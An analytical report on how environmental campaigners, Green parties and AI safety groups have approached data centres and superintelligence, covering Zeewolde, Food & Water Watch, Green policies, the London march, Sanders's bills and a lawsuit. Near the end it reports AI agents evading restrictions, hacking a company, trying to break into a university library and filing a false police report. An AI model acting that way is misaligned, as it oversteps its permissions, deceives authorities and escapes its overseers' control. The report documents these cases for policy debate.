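The Dutch village of Zeewolde shows what local opposition to a data centre can achieve and what outside help it needs. Early in 2021 Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, announced plans for five server halls on 166 hectares of farmland outside the village. According to NL Times' *Court strikes down Meta's data center plans in Zeewolde* (2023), the data centre would have been the largest in the Netherlands. Supporters expected jobs and tax revenue. Opponents thought it far too big for a village and worried about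 its power use and waste heat. In December 2021 the council voted to change the zoning plan so that Meta could build.

Three months later the village elected a new council. Leefbaar Zeewolde, a local party that opposed the data centre, doubled its seats to ten and won a one-seat majority. Its leader, Tom Zonneveld, credited the data centre for the victory but warned that the zoning decision would be very hard to reverse (NL Times, *Facebook data center dealt a blow with Zeewolde election results*, 2022).

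The national government helped the village. In February 2022 it banned new hyperscale data centres for nine months while it wrote new rules, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook parent Meta officially kills Zeewolde data center after pushback in the Netherlands*. The cabinet also refused to approve the sale of part of the site. In July Meta gave up, saying the data centre and the location were not a good match, according to DutchNews.nl's *'Not a good match': Facebook parent drops Zeewolde data centre plan* (2022). In September 2023 a court struck down the plans, so no other company could revive them.

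Zeewolde is a stronger case of localism than Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents examined genetic engineering and then allowed it. Zeewolde's voters removed the council that had approved Meta's data centre. But the state owned land that Meta needed, and a company can build data centres in many countries. Meta announced a large one in Talavera de la Reina, Spain, in the same month as the Zeewolde election. The two projects may not have been alternatives, but the vote did not limit how much computing Meta could do.

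The objections also had nothing to do with AI, which few of the villagers would have connected with a Facebook data centre in 2021. Dutch opponents have since made similar complaints about AI. The government now limits the size of data centres, which used 4.6 per cent of the country's electricity in 2024, but more than 500 people joined a campaign against a 24,000-square-metre centre in the south of Amsterdam. They say it will bring "zero benefits to the area", according to Darroch's *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026). In early November climate groups, including Extinction Rebellion, protested there as part of two days of action at 44 places across Europe. The Firewall's *Datahonger van Big Tech leidt ook in Nederland tot meer datacenters* (2026) reports that the protesters thought construction was going too fast for citizens to have a say. At the end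 of the month Euronews' *Europe's data centre boom faces growing backlash from local communities* (2026) described the opposition as a European trend.

The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity, partly so that Europe depends less on American companies. This gives European governments an answer to campaigners that American governments lack. The argument is awkward for campaigners who distrust those companies, because a European-owned data centre would reduce the companies' power but still need water. One of Low's interviewees said that industrial policy had made it very hard to ask whether Europe needs so much computing at all.

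### From buildings to models

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy report that it said would "keep people first". Mitch Jones, who runs policy and litigation at Food & Water Watch, dismissed it the same day. The group, which was then campaigning against the AI industry's growth, called the report's contents "insincere platitudes" in its statement, *OpenAI Releases Policy Guide to "Keep People First"* (2026).

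By September, Food & Water Watch had a new demand, a law to ban superintelligence. *Congress*, its appeal for supporters to send to their members of Congress, warns that AI might wipe out humanity. It gives loss of control as one reason for the ban, quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that "we could lose control of the future to AI". It also quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, on how fast progress has been. The appeal mentions dirty data centres too, but as something the same people have done on the way to superintelligence.

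The appeal backs a bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to the appeal, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Developers would have to pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator was working and had rules for reviewing models. A new cabinet-level agency would oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The pause makes the proposal stricter than the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement.

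Food & Water Watch distrusts AI companies but now relies on their warnings. The appeal treats these warnings as an admission and calls the people who made them reckless. The group can reasonably believe Altman's fears and not OpenAI's promises, since a company gains from promising to put people first and usually loses by admitting that its product could escape control. Some critics of the industry reject this reasoning because they think talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is.

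The appeal also stretches its main piece of evidence. It says that "top AI scientists" put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10 per cent, but the scientist it cites is Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Hubinger gave that figure as a personal estimate for the next decade and judged current models low-risk. Other researchers have given similar or higher estimates, so the claim is defensible, but the appeal does not explain that Hubinger meant the danger from future systems.

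On 13 November Jones and a colleague, Mark Schlosberg, published the article calling for brakes on advanced AI. In its summary line they describe American companies such as Anthropic as huge threats to "our economy, democracy, and our planet". The group filed the article under data centres, and its concern about AI models has grown out of its data-centre campaign without replacing it. Senator Sanders may have helped to connect the two issues, since he had supported the group's moratorium before the group supported the superintelligence bill. Signing the June letter did not commit the 520 organisations to any of these positions on advanced AI.

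Greenpeace's campaign has stayed closer to the themes in Low's study. In *The energy and environmental impact of AI and how it undermines democracy* (Greenpeace International, April 2026), Leman argues that nobody should call the AI boom progress while it uses up more resources, damages the environment and weakens democracy. Leman cites examples from Ireland to New Jersey and objects to a model of development that "concentrates profit and power" while everyone else pays the costs, much as Lovins objected to nuclear power.

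Friends of the Earth is taking two approaches to AI at once, as it did with geoengineering research. It has signed on to the American campaign against data centres, while its branch for England, Wales and Northern Ireland has helped write advice on using AI. Its American organisation could also apply an old argument to superintelligence, the strict version of precaution that Brent Blackwelder put to senators in 2002. The ETC Group would not need a new argument either, because it included an AI takeover in its chart of possible disasters in 2003.

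## What have Green parties said about AI?

The Green Party of England and Wales had a policy on technologies that could cause human extinction before it had one on AI. In the science and technology chapter of its policies, the party warns that rapid technological change may bring catastrophic threats to human survival (Green Party, 2024). It wants a law applying the precautionary principle to any technology with a plausible risk of "ecocide, catastrophe or human extinction", especially where nobody knows how large or likely the risk is. It would also fund research into such threats. The chapter does not mention AI, and the last change it lists is from January 2018, almost five years before ChatGPT came out.

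Read literally, the extinction clause covers superintelligence. It resembles Gardiner's version of worst-case reasoning, which also requires a realistic threat and an unknown probability. The same chapter includes a demand for a moratorium on releasing GM organisms, which an AI safety advocate who welcomed the clause would probably object to. Green politicians seldom start from the clause when they talk about AI. They usually begin with jobs, surveillance, electricity or American companies.

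| Party or group | Main proposals on AI | Older habits | Extinction risk in the proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | World regulator, ban on autonomous weapons, freeze on new data centres | Precaution, corporate distrust, pacifism | Secondary |
| New Zealand | One-year halt to data-centre consents, rules on deepfakes and data | Localism, corporate distrust | Absent |
| Australia | Digital rights regulator | Corporate distrust | Absent |
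| Greens in the European Parliament | Binding AI law, ban on "nudifier" apps, European-built AI | Corporate distrust, some precaution | Secondary |
| Global Greens, the parties' international network | Human control, systems that people can stop | Precaution | Implied |

### England and Wales

Green Party members adopted an AI policy by an overwhelming majority at their Brighton conference in October 2023. Jack Lenox, a Lancaster city councillor who helped develop it, told them that AI threatened jobs and people's ownership of their creative work. According to North Lancashire Green Party's *Councillor Jack Lenox's AI motion passes at Green Party Conference* (2023), Lenox wanted AI to assist doctors, teachers and lawyers without replacing them, and he wanted a "human-in-the-loop", above all in national security and defence. The party would prohibit remote biometric identification, such as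 live facial recognition, in public spaces. It would also retrain people who lose their jobs, and it saw AI as another reason to introduce the universal basic income it had supported for decades.

Lenox's account of the policy does not mention extinction. Less than a month later the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted a summit at Bletchley Park about the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, and that autumn his government was saying more about extinction than the Greens were.

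In its 2024 election manifesto, the Green Party called for a "precautionary regulatory approach" to AI, as Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) reports, but also saw opportunities in the technology. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, a comparison of the manifestos by political scientists, highlights the Greens' concern about working life.

Extinction entered the party's publicity in September 2026. On the 9th Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave the extinction estimate that Food & Water Watch later quoted. The next day the Greens had a five-point plan. Their science and technology working group had already been drafting it, and the party brought the announcement forward because of the warnings, according to Brown (2026), in *Green Party plan to curb tech giants*, a Sky News report. The five points were:

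1. work with other countries to set up a worldwide body that oversees and regulates AI development;
2. a legal ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without human intervention;
3. public funding for AI "for the public good";
4. protections for workers that keep key decisions in human hands;
5. a plan for Britain to build its own AI infrastructure and stop relying on American technology.

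Only the worldwide body, the Global Greens, responds directly to what Hubinger feared. The weapons ban comes from the peace movement, and nonviolence is one of the six principles in the Global Greens' charter (2023). Britain has no such weapons today, though the government has promised £5 billion for drones and autonomous systems in its defence plan. The third and fifth points would mean building more AI.

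The fifth point is also hard to reconcile with a freeze on approving new data centres, which the party had recently called for because of their energy and water use. A country that wants to stop renting American computers needs data centres for its own. A temporary freeze might allow for both. The party did not say how it would pay for the infrastructure and promised details later.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, agreed that AI needed regulation but called the announcement "a hodge-podge of buzzwords and meaningless phrases". "Regulate AI - to do what?" Onwurah asked, suggesting copyright, security assessments and the protection of people's likenesses as possible answers. The question is fair about the worldwide body, since the plan did not say what it would forbid. Onwurah's examples are weaker criticisms, because the 2023 policy already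 covered creative work and people's rights over their own appearance and voice.

The plan's lead MP, Siân Berry, described it to Sky News in terms of public oversight, safeguards against harmful uses and democratic accountability. Berry is also the party's policing spokesperson, and has warned in a statement on her website that the government's plans for facial recognition, digital ID and the courts could create a toolkit for far-right authoritarians. Someone who comes to AI from work on policing policy will tend to ask who controls a system. That question still matters if nobody controls it, but that case needs different laws.

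The Young Greens had a similar argument about vagueness in January 2026. Short (2026), a member from Durham, proposed a motion for their general meeting that covered topics from energy and water to deepfakes and autonomous weapons. Another member objected that the motion's definition of AI could include a calculator, and suggested choosing a few enforceable goals, such as renewable power for AI infrastructure. Short replied that no precise definition was widely accepted. The text published by the Young Greens lists both autonomous weapons and scientific papers written by generative AI as unethical uses.

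### The resolution from Korea

Lenox's motion drew on UNESCO's recommendations, the EU's AI Act and a resolution that the Global Greens passed in South Korea on 11 June 2023. The Korean and Indonesian parties proposed the resolution and took most of it from a paper by Christine Elwell, who ran a Toronto branch of the Canadian Greens. Elwell wrote about how regulation could keep artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most tasks, under human control.

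Two days before the Global Greens voted on their AI resolution, a panel openly discussed existential risk from AI. The programme in *Green Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by the Heinrich Böll Stiftung, the foundation linked to the German Greens, lists "existential risk" from uncontrolled general AI as a new concern beside discrimination and manipulation. The resolution does not use the phrase, but in it the Global Greens asked for mandatory rules with sanctions, and for human overseers who understand high-risk systems and can safely stop them if necessary. Few AI safety advocates would disagree with those demands. The resolution would also let workers refuse AI projects that lack a legal or moral justification, a right that some staff at AI companies now want.

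"Control" had taken on a narrower meaning by the time of Lenox's speech in Brighton. Elwell's title refers to control of machines as capable as people, and the resolution includes being able to shut a system down. In Lenox's speech, control mostly meant keeping a human in the loop, such as an officer who approves a strike. An officer who approves every strike may still have no way to stop a system that resists.

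The Global Greens' *Korea Declaration* (2023) calls the climate crisis, not AI, an "existential threat."

### New Zealand and Australia

In late July 2026 the New Zealand Greens called for a one-year moratorium on new consents for data centres. A week later they were still the only party with a published AI policy for that year's election, according to The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026). Co-leader Chlöe Swarbrick said the party had started with data centres because they were physical infrastructure with an immediate impact on communities. The moratorium would give the government "breathing room" to write rules for approving them. Local councils or a fast-track panel currently decide on applications under the same requirements as for any other building.

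Industry leaders answered that newer cooling systems recycle their water, and that long contracts with data centres help pay for new wind and solar farms. Both claims can be true, but no New Zealand rule requires developers to use such cooling or to protect households from higher power prices. Labour preferred to make operators underwrite new renewable electricity. That would address much of the Greens' complaint without a halt, and some developers might welcome it.

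Swarbrick said of AI that "there very clearly is opportunity here," and that New Zealand was sleepwalking into the biggest industrial revolution and had to decide whether to be in charge of it. She was talking about the country's control over its economy, whereas an AI safety advocate could use the same words to warn that humans might lose control of AI.

In its manifesto, *Technology helping, not harming*, the Green Party of Aotearoa New Zealand says decisions about technology should be under democratic control instead of being left to "overseas corporations who prioritise shareholders over citizens". It would regulate AI to make its use safe, transparent and accurate, and cites deepfakes and scams as examples of misuse. It would also adopt rules for data and AI written by Te Kāhui Raraunga, a Māori organisation, across the public sector, because it thinks unaccountable platforms exploit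 Māori culture. This is a form of localism in which the community that can refuse a technology is a people, wherever its members live. Residents near a data centre can object to its noise, but they have no comparable claim over what a company does with their language and stories.

The New Zealand Greens were milder in office. In July 2020 James Shaw, then the party's co-leader and the minister for statistics, launched an Algorithm Charter in which government agencies promised to explain how they used algorithms and to check them for bias. Signing was voluntary, and the charter did not cover companies. Holding office may explain part of the difference, but the charter also predates ChatGPT, and hardly anyone in New Zealand was arguing about AI data centres at the time.

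For the 2025 election, the Australian Greens proposed an Independent Regulator of Digital Rights, which would start in July 2026, according to the Parliamentary Budget Office's summary. Developers or users of AI that could harm the public would have to complete a Digital Rights Impact Assessment. The regulator would also open up more of the data held by large technology firms and establish who is accountable when AI goes wrong. The assessment works like an environmental impact statement, the document Jeremy Rifkin used to delay the release of the frost bacteria. It could in principle make a company explain a catastrophic risk, but the term "digital rights" suggests a focus on people whom algorithms have treated unfairly.

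### The Greens in the European Parliament

The European Greens first approached AI as a surveillance issue. In a May 2021 resolution, they called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance and strict regulation of any algorithm that police or other authorities use to score citizens for risk (European Greens, 2021). They also raised concerns about mining metals for digital technology, similar to those environmental NGOs now raise about data centres.

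The group brought these concerns to its work on the AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI and puts heavier duties on high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants. Developers of the largest general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, must assess and reduce "systemic risks". A 2025 code of practice, which helps companies comply, includes loss of control among those risks. The duties on systemic risk are the part of the law that matters most to AI safety advocates.

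The Greens' own publicity emphasised other parts of the law. Their group, Greens/EFA, welcomed it as a historic step towards ethical AI governance, and an earlier statement was headlined *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies*. The group's general position, set out in *Digital future*, is that AI has many useful applications, that humans must answer for its mistakes, and that the interests of "Big Tech" must not come before those of ordinary people. The group also expects smart technology to save energy.

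In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that would postpone some of its rules. Business groups had asked for more time, but the Greens saw the package as an attempt to weaken the law. When talks broke down in April 2026, Kim van Sparrentak, one of the Greens' negotiators, blamed "a German EPP coup together with the far right" (Greens/EFA, *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right*, 2026). The EPP is the main centre-right group in the European Parliament.

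In June the Parliament approved the package, with fixed deadlines for the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The Greens had secured a ban on nudifier apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, after proposing it in the committee stage. In Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026), van Sparrentak says they turned an attempt to weaken the rules into "a Green win especially for women and children". This was a good result, since a group with a small share of the seats can't often stop a package that the centre-right wants. It also suggests that Greens will fight hardest over harms whose victims can already speak publicly, which is not yet true of harms from superintelligence.

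Some Greens also want Europe to have more powerful AI. In May 2026 the Parliament debated Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* reports that the Czech Green Markéta Gregorová wanted Europe to get access to Mythos "at any cost and as quickly as possible". Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had worked on the AI Act, asked for "European AI defence troops" and a defence shield using European technology, such as that of the French developer Mistral.

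The German Greens' pacifism of 1980 has little influence here, and the party had already moved away from it by supporting NATO's war over Kosovo in 1999 and weapons for Ukraine after 2022. The party still distrusts American companies, but Lagodinsky drew a different conclusion from that distrust than a Greenpeace campaigner would. If Europe depends on a dangerous technology that others own, it can try to stop the technology or own part of it. AI safety advocates mostly dislike the second choice, because another serious competitor makes a pause harder to agree on.

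### Germany's Greens in government

Green positions in and out of government differed most clearly during the negotiations over the AI Act. In June 2023, the Greens in the European Parliament backed a draft with binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. That November, the governments of France, Italy and Germany, where the Greens were part of the ruling coalition, circulated a joint paper opposing such duties. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead, and argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

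Germany's economy ministry, then run by the Green politician Robert Habeck, helped produce the paper. Franziska Brantner, a Green junior minister there, defended it as a balance between opportunities and risks. So Greens in Berlin were resisting rules that their colleagues in Brussels wanted. The final law included binding duties anyway, with the strictest for the largest models.

The Greens were governing with the Social Democrats and the liberal Free Democrats, whose digital minister welcomed the paper more warmly than Brantner did, so its position may not be what the Greens would have chosen alone. But they also had their own reasons to support it. As economy minister, Habeck had to consider German start-ups, and Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, was then trying to build a rival to the American models. He had earlier kept nuclear reactors running for a few extra months because the country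 needed electricity. In both cases, a Green minister was responsible for dealing with a shortage, which campaigners are not.

The party also continued to hear from critics. In April 2024 it invited Amba Kak, who helps to run AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, to speak at its conference on shaping AI. In *AI Now Co-ED Amba Kak Speech*, she argues that AI as people know it is a product of concentrated power in the American tech industry, and that claims by start-ups, including European ones, to be competitive are probably overblown. If Kak is right, Lagodinsky's shield would depend on American computing. Germany's Greens have wanted both to limit the big companies and to help their smaller rivals, and so far they have not had to choose between the two.

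### Has any Green party backed a ban on superintelligence?

Individual Greens have gone further than their parties' programmes. The four MPs who support ControlAI's campaign, including Berry, have publicly accepted that superintelligence could be catastrophic. The five-point plan Berry led did not include a ban.

When the plan appeared, the Greens already had a proposed ban they could support. Two days earlier, the Labour MP Alex Sobel had introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it and to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) lists Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians among the signatories. The government said the bill was not the right approach,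 and a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law without government help. The Greens have a stronger reason than most parties to support the bill, because under their written policy a plausible risk of extinction is enough to justify doing so.

In September 2025, Lagodinsky joined Nobel laureates and former heads of state in signing an international appeal. The signatories urged governments to agree by 2026 on "red lines" for uses of AI that should never be permitted (Euronews, 2025). Banning particular uses is a familiar Green position, as with facial recognition and nudifier apps. Superintelligence is harder to address this way because the danger may begin when a company builds and tests the system, before anyone uses it.

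Other parties have been moving in the same direction. In October 2026, European lawmakers compared the risks of AI with those of nuclear weapons and supported talks with China and the United States (Soares, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, 2026). The following month, the Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that included a call for an international agreement (The Brussels Times, *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026).

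That leaves an opening, which the entrepreneur Andrea Venzon described in May 2026 in *We Built Green Parties to protect the Environment*. Venzon complained that AI had no political movement of its own, as workers and the environment eventually did, and wanted one that would govern the technology without opposing it. Most Green parties would say they already offer this. By September, the Green Party of England and Wales had made a crackdown on tech companies a new political priority, but it had gone more than eight years without applying its policy on extinction to any technology.

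## Where have environmental and AI safety groups acted together?

The fullest example so far of environmental and AI safety groups acting together is a march through London on 28 February 2026, which a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion helped PauseAI to organise. It took place six months before the Green Party of England and Wales began to warn publicly about extinction from AI. More often, the two sides have separately backed the same politician or signed different documents about the same companies. The table lists the main actions of 2026, including some that only one side joined.

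| Action | Environmental side | AI safety side | How close the cooperation was |
|---|---|---|---|
| London march, February | Global Action Plan, Extinction Rebellion volunteers | PauseAI UK | Joint event, separate aims |
| Data-centre moratorium bill, March | Food & Water Watch | None named by the sponsors | Endorsement only |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March | No environmental NGO among the organisations shown | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI | Shared text, one side missing |
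| Canadian statement on superintelligence | One former environmental campaigner, as an MP | ControlAI | Individual signatures |
| Superintelligence ban bill, September | Food & Water Watch | Some employees of AI companies | Separate endorsements |
| Lawsuit against five AI companies, November | None | The Alliance for Secure AI, with lawyers from an AI safety group | Joint legal case, one side missing |

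### The London march

PauseAI UK's main partner was Pull the Plug, which former film story editor Harry Atkinson and Extinction Rebellion co-founder Frieda Lurken had set up a few months earlier. According to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. In a citizens' assembly, members of the public, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and agree on recommendations. Extinction Rebellion has long demanded one on the climate, but Transformer notes that such proposals have rarely got far.

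Two smaller groups also took part. Assemble promotes citizens' assemblies, and Mad Youth Organise campaigns against corporations it blames for making people ill. The organisers said they had support from Global Action Plan, a British environmental charity that coordinated several demonstrations against data centres the same weekend.

PauseAI supplied the march's demand, which was that the head of every AI company support a pause in principle, meaning that they would stop if everyone else stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked. PauseAI thought it had already won over Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, so its main targets were OpenAI and Anthropic. It first advertised the event as PauseAI UK's *AI Safety March* and later as PauseAI's *March Against the Machines*. The new title suggested a broader protest against technology, but the demand stayed the same and did not mention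 electricity or water.

About 300 people were marching at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer put the turnout in the thousands, far more than either organiser claimed. The march was still much larger than PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people.

Protesters marched from OpenAI's London office, stopping outside Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. Its organising director, Irina Tavera, also warned about autonomous weapons and argued that governments could cooperate on AI as they had on nuclear weapons. Rachael Kent, a lecturer at King's College London who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Transformer reported that the crowd included picture-book illustrators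 afraid of losing their work and many people worried about data centres and water. One man with a degree in computational intelligence cited Bostrom's example of an AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

When a passer-by asked an Extinction Rebellion volunteer what people feared most about AI, the volunteer thought first of war and surveillance. The volunteer found those hard to explain to a stranger, so began with "something more tangible", the energy and water that data centres use. Other campaigners who start with data centres may also have fears that they find harder to explain.

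The two sides also meant different things by "a loss of control". The volunteer wrote that many marchers felt it because AI was appearing in workplaces, schools and public services before anyone had asked whether people wanted it. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted in a PauseAI (2026) press release, used the phrase to warn about superintelligence that could wipe out humanity. An employer could fix the first problem by consulting staff properly, but that would do nothing about the second. The volunteer comes closer to PauseAI's position in calling for strong safeguards "before systems become too powerful to regulate".

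After the march, the groups shared hot food and held an assembly where people discussed their fears and the safeguards they wanted. The groups kept separate aims. PauseAI said in its press release that it wanted a global pause on the most advanced research, while Pull the Plug wanted to stop the harms of existing products and put those products under democratic oversight. Lurken told Transformer there were "good points on both sides" and that people did not have to choose between them.

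These aims could conflict. An assembly might hear the evidence and let the companies carry on, while PauseAI would presumably still want a pause. In 1977, the citizens' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, let Harvard carry on with genetic engineering. The organisers didn't have to resolve this conflict in February, because the British government was offering neither an assembly nor a pause.

PauseAI UK later called the march "a great success of coalition building". Extinction Rebellion has since taken a larger part in AI protests, including a Downing Street march with Pull the Plug in December.

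### Two bills from Senator Sanders

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has sponsored one bill that started from the concerns of environmental groups and another that started from those of AI safety advocates. The first, which Sanders announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on 25 March 2026, would stop the construction of data centres across the United States until national safeguards were in place. Bernie Sanders's Senate office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists what those safeguards must ensure:

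- AI is safe and effective, so that companies cannot release products that threaten people's wellbeing, their rights or "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains;
- AI does not raise electricity prices, harm communities or destroy the environment.

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, requires all of these safeguards, so a data centre that ran entirely on wind power would still have to wait for rules on AI safety, and a laboratory with a well-tested model would still have to wait for rules on pollution. Few proposals have tied the two movements' concerns together so closely. The announcement also cites the 2023 pause letter, and the bill's first finding is that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI.

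However, the bill is a clumsy way to prevent a catastrophe, because it would leave existing data centres running and companies could keep training new models in them. The sponsors tried to stop construction from moving abroad by including a ban on exports of AI computing equipment to countries without similar safeguards. The ban would extend the bill's effects well beyond the towns that object to a data centre.

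The balance shifted slightly when Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine co-sponsors. In her House office's announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the safety condition refers to "long-term economic and social stability", where the March announcement had "the future of humanity". The later announcement also describes a duty to report each data centre's water use, energy use and wastewater. Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society, but her examples were surveillance, fake sexual images and electricity bills.

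In *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket*, Food & Water Watch praised Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez for their leadership and urged Congress to pass the bill, mainly because of rising energy costs, as the title shows. Common Dreams describes the group as a key backer. According to Food & Water Watch, Greenpeace USA, Friends of the Earth and the Green Party of the United States' EcoAction Committee signed its earlier letter asking for a moratorium. Their signatures are not endorsements of the bill, because the letter was sent in December 2025 and the bill was announced the following March.

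Labour groups also endorsed the data-centre bill, including the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the union National Nurses United. The AAUP objected partly to university administrators signing multimillion-dollar AI contracts without a clear educational use. Neither the AAUP nor Sanders's office named an AI safety organisation among the bill's supporters.

Sanders announced the second bill with Representative Greg Casar on 3 September, after OpenAI had admitted that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had evaded its restrictions in July and hacked another company. Food & Water Watch's September appeal supports this bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, individuals who break the ban would face up to 20 years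 in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", losing the right to do business. American diplomats would also have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

This is much closer to what ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want, though an advocate who shares Bostrom's hopes for advanced technology might hesitate to support a permanent ban. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is also broad, covering even a system that someone could easily modify to match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released Astra, a model that its president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent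 AI* (2026). If that was right, the ban might apply to a system already on the market.

The summary of the September bill contains no rules on water, electricity or land. A company could obey the ban and keep building data centres, so supporting the bill did nothing for Food & Water Watch's original campaign. The group's support for this bill is therefore better evidence of a change of mind than its support for the March bill.

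Several employees of leading AI companies also endorsed the ban, which its sponsors formally unveiled on 23 September (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors named no endorsing organisations in their announcement. Advocacy groups often declare their support separately, as Food & Water Watch did, so a group's absence from the announcement is weak evidence that it disagrees. Still, Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, is the clear example of a group that has backed both bills.

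### Who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration?

In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute took part in a much broader attempt at coalition. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for people to remain in charge of AI. Its site displays the logos of 42 organisations, including ControlAI, PauseAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and religious and parents' groups. Both conservative and progressive organisations are represented.

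None of the 42 organisations is an environmental NGO. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Food & Water Watch, the Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity are all missing. Three of the 42 do some environmental work. Ekō, which opposes corporate abuses, has campaigned on palm oil and pesticides. The B Team is a group of business leaders that promotes sustainability. Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, has a climate programme.

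Public Citizen also connects the declaration to older campaigns against technology. Ralph Nader founded the group in 1971, and later that decade it became one of the main national opponents of nuclear power. Another Nader organisation, the Center for Study of Responsive Law, also signed. The anti-nuclear movement is therefore represented through its consumer advocacy groups.

The environmental groups may have refused to sign, or nobody may have asked them. Timing may also explain their absence, since Low had found few settled positions on AI the year before, and Food & Water Watch did not call for a superintelligence ban until September. The declaration's supporters don't seem to have emphasised the environment either. In its public petition *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), Ekō says the people behind the declaration asked for help in making it "the largest public campaign on AI in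 history". The petition covers surveillance, children, propaganda and jobs, but mentions energy only once, as a cost on household bills.

### A former Greenpeace campaigner signs in Canada

ControlAI's Canadian statement asks Canada to negotiate an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence, with a "trust but verify" system of checks. The supporters ControlAI lists include an environmentalist but no Green Party members. The environmentalist is Steven Guilbeault, a Liberal MP who worked for Greenpeace, climbed Toronto's CN Tower in a climate protest in 2001 and was environment minister from 2021 to 2025. Jonathan Wilkinson, his Liberal predecessor as environment minister, also signed.

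Four Conservative MPs signed, and Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which supports Quebec's independence. The list in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* adds three senators. Neither list includes any Greens or any MPs from the left-wing New Democratic Party.

The absence of a Green is partly explained by the 2025 election, which left the party with a single MP, Elizabeth May, and it doesn't show that the party disagrees. It is still odd, since a Canadian Green wrote the paper behind the Global Greens' 2023 resolution on keeping AI under human control. The statement's language may have appealed more to the other parties because it presents superintelligence as a danger to national security, an argument that is easier for a Conservative to accept than for a party with roots in the peace movement.

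Guilbeault signed as a politician, and his signature does not commit Greenpeace. The pattern is the same in Britain, where ControlAI's list of supporters includes the four Green MPs at Westminster and four Scottish Green members of the Scottish Parliament (Patrick Harvie, Ross Greer, Ariane Burgess and Maggie Chapman). Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who once edited the environmental magazine *The Ecologist*, also signed. But the British statement is milder than the Canadian one. It warns of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, while the Canadian statement calls for a prohibition.

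### Public Citizen goes to court

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists cases in which AI agents acted without human instruction. One tried to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library, and another sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs also quote the companies' leaders on the chance of a catastrophe, and conclude that the companies can't reliably control what they are building. Food & Water Watch used the same kind of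 evidence in its September appeal to Congress.

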